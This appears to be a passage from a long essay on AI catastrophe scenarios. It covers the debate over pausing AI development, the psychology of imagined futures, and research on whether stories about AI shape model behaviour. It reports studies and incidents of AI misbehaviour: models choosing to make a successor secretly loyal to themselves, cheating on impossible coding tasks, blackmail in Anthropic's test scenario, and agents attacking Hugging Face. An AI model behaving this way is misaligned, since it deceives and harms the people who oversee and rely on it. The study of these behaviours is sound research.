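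Some people want to go much further than Amodei. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and his colleagues want the whole industry to pause, and then want governments to reach an international agreement.

The break-even example helps show where these disagreements lie. Anthropic has put off training its next large model by six weeks. At a 20% risk, that would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 0.07 percentage points and delayed the benefits by no more than six weeks. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover at 50% on the fastest and easiest route. At that level, a year's pause would need to cut the risk by only 0.38 percentage points, assuming that a takeover is as bad as extinction. Someone who accepts his estimate can still oppose the pause, but has to argue that it would achieve almost nothing or make things worse. Someone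 who thinks the risk is below 0.75% can oppose it simply because people would die waiting for the benefits, unless they also count future generations.

A pause could well make things worse. If Anthropic stopped for a year and an equally dangerous rival launched on the original date, there would be no delay and no reduction in risk. If the rival's AI were five points riskier, Anthropic's pause would have raised the risk by five points. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire:

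- Governments exempt military projects, so the work moves to places with less public oversight.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends.
- The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse another one when it would help.
- A short pause turns into a permanent ban.

He prefers that the leading company use part of its lead to work on safety, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he also says the leaders are only a few months apart, so there is little lead to use. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Plan A, which delays superhuman AI until 2040, would require far more.

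The apparent conflict between Bostrom's preference for a late pause and the calls to stop now is partly about when superhuman AI will arrive. If Lifland and his colleagues are right that AI could take over AI research in 2027, the late stage at which Bostrom thinks a pause would help most may be close. If superhuman AI is 15 years away, a pause in 2027 could be premature, as Bostrom warns. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work in both cases.

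That favours a rule for deciding when to launch over a fixed launch date. In the last of Bostrom's models, developers test the finished AI repeatedly, launch if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines are crude. An AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If both risks seemed equally likely beforehand, five passes in a row would raise the probability that the AI has the lower risk from 50% to only 64%. Such tests could prevent an obviously terrible launch, but they couldn't show whether another year's delay had cut the risk by half a percentage point.

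A rule of this kind also needs someone outside the company to see the results. METR compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 and found, according to KSL, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic co-founder McCandlish cites METR's study of the company's acceleration as an example of why outside evaluators are a good idea. He says in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

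## Whether imagining good and bad futures helps to steer

People have to write the rules for launching superhuman AI before such an AI exists, so they must rely partly on imagined futures. Scenario writers hope that imagining helps in four ways. Telling a plan as a story exposes gaps in it. A picture of a good future gives planners a goal to work back from. Someone who has read about a danger may notice its early signs sooner. And a vivid description of a future can move people to act when a bare probability wouldn't.

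All four depend on readers believing a story to roughly the right degree. Psychologists have studied how stories affect belief since the 1970s, and much of what they found is discouraging.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

The best-known experiment took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, divided 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would completely suspend diplomatic relations, both in 1983.

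The second event can't be more probable than the first, because relations are suspended in both. But the group that read about Poland gave an average probability of 0.47%, while the other group gave 0.14%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. People who read only about the suspension had to think of a reason themselves, and many presumably couldn't find a good one.

Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same error when each person judged both the detailed event and the broader one, and they found it among experts as well as lay people.

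A long AI scenario contains many such reasons. Before reading one, someone might put the chance of an AI takeover by 2035 at 5%. After reading about a stolen model, a frightened committee and a 6–4 vote, the same person might put the chance of a takeover happening in exactly that way at 15%, even though each added step should have lowered the estimate.

The Istanbul result shows that at least one of the two averages was wrong, but not which, so it doesn't give readers a reason to go back to 5%. The analysts who read about Poland may have exaggerated, or the others may have overlooked an obvious route to a crisis. If a scenario includes a route they hadn't considered, readers have reason to raise their estimate of the broad outcome somewhat, but that one route can't be likelier than all the routes together.

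Merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the American election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll proposed that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it, and that picturing it once makes it easier to picture again.

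If this explanation is right, the effect should also reverse when an event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds tested this with an invented disease. Some students imagined catching a version with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and then thought they were more likely to get it. Others tried to imagine a version with an inflamed liver and vague disorientation, which made them think they were less likely to get it.

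That matters for the singularity because some of its outcomes are much easier to picture than others. Nearly everyone can imagine a pandemic, but hardly anyone can imagine daily life in a world two hundred times as rich, or the kind of mind that Vinge called strongly superhuman. Nobody seems to have tested whether the disease result carries over to these futures. If it does, asking people to imagine them all could make the pandemic seem more likely and the others less likely, for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

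### Several stories and one total

Scenario planners usually write several scenarios because a single gripping story can mislead. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that considering several scenarios can make people overestimate the likelihood of each. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which experts worked through possible futures, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. As the experts considered each future in detail, it seemed more likely to them, until the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%.

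The exercise was meant to open people's minds, but its harmful effect was larger among the experts he calls foxes, who already draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his study.

Making the probabilities sum to one is worth doing, but the chance of catastrophe will still depend on how many good and bad futures people wrote. Suppose people tend to give 20% to each story when they have worked through several on the same side, and 40% to a story that stands alone on its side. One workshop writes four catastrophes and one good future. Its members give the catastrophes 80% in total and the good future 40%, which makes 120%. Scaling the total down to 100% puts the chance of catastrophe at 67%. A second workshop writes one catastrophe and four good futures, and the same correction puts the chance of catastrophe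 at 33%.

It is better to estimate the probability of each broad outcome before anyone reads a story, and then divide it among that outcome's scenarios and a remainder for routes nobody thought of. If a story gives someone a good reason to change a broad estimate, they can state it. The Centre for Future Generations and the British government's planners avoid the problem by giving no probabilities, but readers will still form impressions of how likely each scenario is, and nobody checks whether those impressions add up.

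The controlled evidence on whether scenario planning improves decisions is thin. In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made people less likely to change their choice when the same options were worded differently, which is an improvement. Paul Schoemaker (1993) reported that students who had built scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which should also help because most people's ranges are too narrow.

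These effects on judgment were seen over an afternoon, though. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned companies or ministries to use scenarios and compared how they fared over the next ten years, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The evidence for long-term benefits consists largely of cases such as Shell in 1973, which people remember because events resembled one of its scenarios, and they forget companies that prepared carefully for something that never happened.

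### Gaps and early signs

The claim that stories expose gaps in plans has less need of a trial, because readers can look at a gap for themselves. In Plan A, a treaty lets America and China inspect each other's data centres, and writing out the years after it is signed exposed a gap. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten, so the writers had to decide what a cheating government would do with the other 1.5%. They calculated that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with those chips, so the treaty has to achieve its purpose within about that time. A policy paper could have included this calculation, but it could also have left it out without anyone noticing.

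Writing a scenario mainly benefits the writers, who have to answer the question. Someone who only reads the finished story gets the answer and may never realise there was a question. This is one reason to have officials help write scenarios or take part in role-play, rather than just send them the result.

It is less clear that scenarios help people recognise early signs. Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over programming in early 2026, and a reader who believed it could have prepared. But people who learn what to look for from a memorable story may overlook other things. A security team that had learned about rogue AI only from AI 2027 would have been watching for a patient schemer like Agent-4, not for agents that wrote down their reasons in plain English, as those that attacked Hugging Face did. The team could guard against this by listing,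 for several different stories, what it expects to see, by when, and what would show that the story is wrong.

### Who read AI 2027, and what they did

This scenario has had more attention than any other scenario of superhuman AI. Semafor reports that it "made waves across tech and politics circles around the world". In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it.

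Vance's next answer is more informative. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and America might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI. The winning side in the fatal vote of AI 2027's race ending makes roughly the same argument. Two months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

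AI 2027 reached one of the most powerful readers it could have, but there is no public sign that it changed the policy it warned against. It may have had effects that outsiders can't see, such as an official asking harder questions in a meeting or hiring someone who had read it. But to show that a scenario changed a policy, someone would have to identify a decision that would have been different without it, and nobody has done so.

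Actual events seem to have had more influence than scenarios. New research results made Christiano more worried, and Amodei called for a slowdown two months after the attack on Hugging Face. It is plausible that scenarios had prepared people to take such events seriously, and researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could give one group of officials a scenario and another group a plain list of the same facts and arguments, then some months later ask both what they would do about an ambiguous safety test when a rival is two months behind. If the groups answered alike, the story format would not have changed their answers, but it would still have some value because far more people finish a story than a list.

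### Fear, hope and getting people to act

Semafor's writer thinks the AI safety movement has relied on fear, and wonders whether a hopeful message about prosperity might persuade more people. Kokotajlo replied that his group's goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. He expected to annoy many people with clumsy framing, and hoped others would turn the analysis into an inspiring plan.

Psychological research gives this suggestion some support. In a study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982), cited by Sherman and colleagues, some householders heard about the advantages of cable television, while others had to imagine themselves enjoying it. Nearly half of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about a fifth of the others. But the householders could subscribe easily and on their own, and no one can bring about an arms treaty that way.

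Pleasant fantasies can also reduce effort. Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002) followed students who were looking for their first job. Those who thought they were likely to succeed did better than average, but those who often daydreamed about success sent fewer applications, got fewer offers and earned less two years later. The study can't prove that daydreaming was the cause, but it suggests that a hopeful scenario should spend most of its pages on the obstacles to reaching the future it describes, as Plan A's does.

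Plan A also shows that a change of tone may achieve little. It promises faster growth than any economy has ever had, but Semafor reports that accelerationists still dismissed it as "doomer" thinking.

### Imagining a future worth having

In December 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, announced a worldbuilding contest with $100,000 in prizes. Teams had to describe the world of 2045, at least five years after AI reached general human-level abilities. They wrote a timeline of the years up to then, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, and answers to questions about matters such as inequality and how people kept AI under control.

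The rules required a world in which there had been no major war or other global catastrophe and the future looked bright. A contest needs rules like these, because otherwise many entries would have ended in an early catastrophe. But they let every team assume success at the most difficult part. A team could say that a treaty or a new alignment method had made AI safe, and the judges couldn't easily penalise it for not knowing how. The yearly timeline partly remedied this by making teams say roughly when each thing happened.

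The same institute organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the largest AIs. The letter affected public debate far more than the contest did, but none of the companies training these AIs paused.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit founded in 1986 to think about future technologies, has a longer-running programme named after existential hope. It publishes interviews in which scientists describe futures they would like, and teaches people to write their own. Its most useful product for policy is probably *AI Pathways* (2025), which describes two routes to 2035. In one, societies choose powerful AI tools that don't pursue goals on their own. In the other, AI development is spread across many groups, which concentrate on technologies that favour defence, such as better computer security and early detection of epidemics. Neither route leads to an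 all-powerful machine that solves every problem, so both are easier to compare with what governments are doing now. They also remind readers that superhuman AI isn't the only possible future.

None of these programmes has published good evidence that taking part changes what people later do. The main argument for them is Alexander's, on Astral Codex Ten, that people can't regulate AI sensibly if they can't picture it going well. He seems right that many people can't picture this. But people can steer away from a disaster without picturing a good future, and doing so is more urgent for someone who expects an AI takeover within a year.

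### MacAskill's case for a waypoint

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks avoiding catastrophe is much too modest an aim. In his essay series *Better Futures* (2025), he treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving humanity would get only 10% of the value it could have had, the expected value of the future is 8% of what it could have been.

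| Situation | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| The future becomes as good as possible | 80% | 100 | 80 |

Making the future as good as possible gains 72 points, 36 times the 2 points gained by eliminating the risk of extinction.

The ratio depends heavily on the second number. If a surviving humanity would get 70% of the possible value, the gains are 14 and 24 points, and the two problems are of similar size. MacAskill defends a low number because he thinks a single serious wrong, such as mistreating digital minds, can cost a future most of its value even while everyone in it feels content. Someone who thinks that a world of free, healthy and prosperous people already has most of the possible value won't accept this. The table also compares complete solutions,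 which nobody is offering. If an extra year of work could remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but do almost nothing to improve the distant future, the work on extinction would come first.

MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which humanity could still reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a state, for example, the risk of catastrophe would be low, no small group would have permanent power, and people with different values would have the time and freedom to argue about what to do next. He doesn't recommend describing the best future and trying to build it. People who tried this in the past usually left out something important, and we probably would too. He also rejects fixing whatever problem looks most urgent, because that gives no guidance about where the fixes lead.

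A planner can therefore ask, without needing a theory of the good, whether people who later think a decision was wrong could undo it. Tegmark's benevolent dictator does badly by this test because its subjects can't change the rules, however pleasant its sectors are. His gatekeeper does better in most respects, but nobody can ever dismiss it. A treaty that halts AI for ten years and then requires a new vote does better than a permanent ban.

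However, a society that keeps its options open can usually still choose a terrible future as well as a wonderful one, and ruling out the terrible ones may require the kind of permanent authority that viatopia is meant to avoid. Keeping options open also takes time, so it has the same drawbacks as any other delay.

### Do catastrophe stories crowd out other problems?

Some critics think stories of rogue AI do harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk. They found bold, poorly supported claims, frequent comparisons of AI to a human rival, and little about the companies, infrastructure and politics that any powerful AI would depend on. They argue that extreme stories attract media attention, divide the public into camps and pull lawmakers towards hypothetical dangers. Meanwhile, a few companies are gaining control of services that societies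 rely on, and police forces use AI against vulnerable people.

Stories of AI catastrophe have reached politics. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A Californian bill of 2024, which an AI safety group helped to draft, would have required companies to test whether their models could cause catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. The warnings have therefore had some influence on what politicians say and consider, which is more than anyone has shown for AI 2027 by itself.

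The review searched two journal databases in September 2024, but most of the detailed arguments about AI catastrophe appear in books, blogs and reports from research groups. Its 81 articles may therefore be a poor sample of the best arguments. The search also came before AI 2027 was published and before AIs had attacked real companies. The review partly acknowledges these limits.

The charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms can also be partly tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about existential risk from AI, while others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The existential risk headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whatever they read, participants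 remained more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

That answer is good for the public but weaker for legislatures, where a committee that spends its spring on one bill has less time for another. Some rules would help with both kinds of problem. Outside inspectors with a right to see how a company trains and uses its AIs could look for both hidden goals and discrimination. Scenarios of gradual change, such as Slow Capture, are also largely about dependence on a few powerful firms. Bareis and colleagues want people to study how societies already rely on AI, because any out-of-control AI would need that reliance. A scenario writer could take that advice and write a better scenario.

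### Stories that AIs read

AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of text, including stories about killer robots, research papers on deception by AI, and probably AI 2027 itself. A model learns from this text how people expect an AI to behave. If it then behaves that way, the text will have helped cause what it warns about. The researcher Alex Turner calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

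*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the others on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, written as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film plots. In these documents, AIs faced a serious temptation and either gave in or resisted.

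The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on a passage about Agent-4 in AI 2027, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers | On topics the invented documents didn't cover | After further training as an assistant |
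|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs, only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Extra documents about good AIs, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Extra documents about good AIs, only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The last column uses the questions from the first, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

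The good documents had a very large effect, and most of it survived the further training. The effect of the bad ones is harder to interpret. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% may mostly reflect a small model's lack of consistent behaviour. The model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Bad documents at the end of the initial training, however, did lasting damage.

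The experiment has other limits. The researchers could afford only one run for each condition, so some differences may be due to chance. The models answered questions about what an AI would do, but they were too weak to do those things themselves. The further training didn't include the long reinforcement learning on scored tasks that leading companies now use, which is where Christiano thinks the trouble starts. The invented documents also closely resembled the questions. Uplifting fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, helped much less.

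### Larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The copies still ranked in the expected order on the original questions, though the differences were smaller than in the small models. The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the copies trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, for instance on impossible coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, the three copies did about equally well on average, and the one trained on documents about bad AIs sometimes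 behaved best.

OpenAI's researchers suspect that any documents about alignment, good or bad, make the subject more prominent in the model, and that later training builds on this. They don't claim to have explained the result.

Anthropic got a more encouraging result with its blackmail scenario. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude had probably treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories do. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

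Stories helped at Anthropic and hardly at all at OpenAI. There could be many reasons, since the two companies used different documents and different training. One may be that Anthropic's stories described the characters' reasoning at length. When Anthropic's researchers trained a model on examples of AIs resisting temptation, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but when the AIs in the examples also explained their values, it fell to about 3%.

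The kind of test may matter too. The blackmail scenario reads like fiction, and it was one of the few tests outside the original questions on which OpenAI's model did better after reading about good AIs than after reading about bad ones. An impossible coding task doesn't read like fiction. Perhaps stories shape what an AI does when it seems to be in a story, while scored training shapes what it does at work. The attack on Hugging Face looks much more like the second kind of case. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that their documents would stop an AI from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

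A much rougher comparison also suggests that AIs don't simply copy the fictional robots in their training data. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall the important decisions of AIs and robots in 824 works, mostly science fiction. Human judges approved of only 21.2% of those decisions, but of 79.4% of what a current model chose in the same situations. The judged sample had only 51 questions, and the recalled plots were sometimes wrong. Adding a hostile instruction lowered approval of the current model's choices to 23.3%, about the same as for the fictional machines.

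The experiments give people little reason to stop writing catastrophe scenarios for fear that an AI will be trained on them. The invented documents in *Alignment Pretraining* came to about five billion tokens, as much text as a hundred thousand copies of a scenario the length of a short novel. Developers also choose their models' training data, and adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Once a model had been trained on the documents about good AIs, removing other text about AI lowered its rate of misaligned answers only from 9% to 7% after the further training. A developer who removed every warning about rogue AI would get that small gain, but the model would have much less information about a problem that companies increasingly want their models to help solve.
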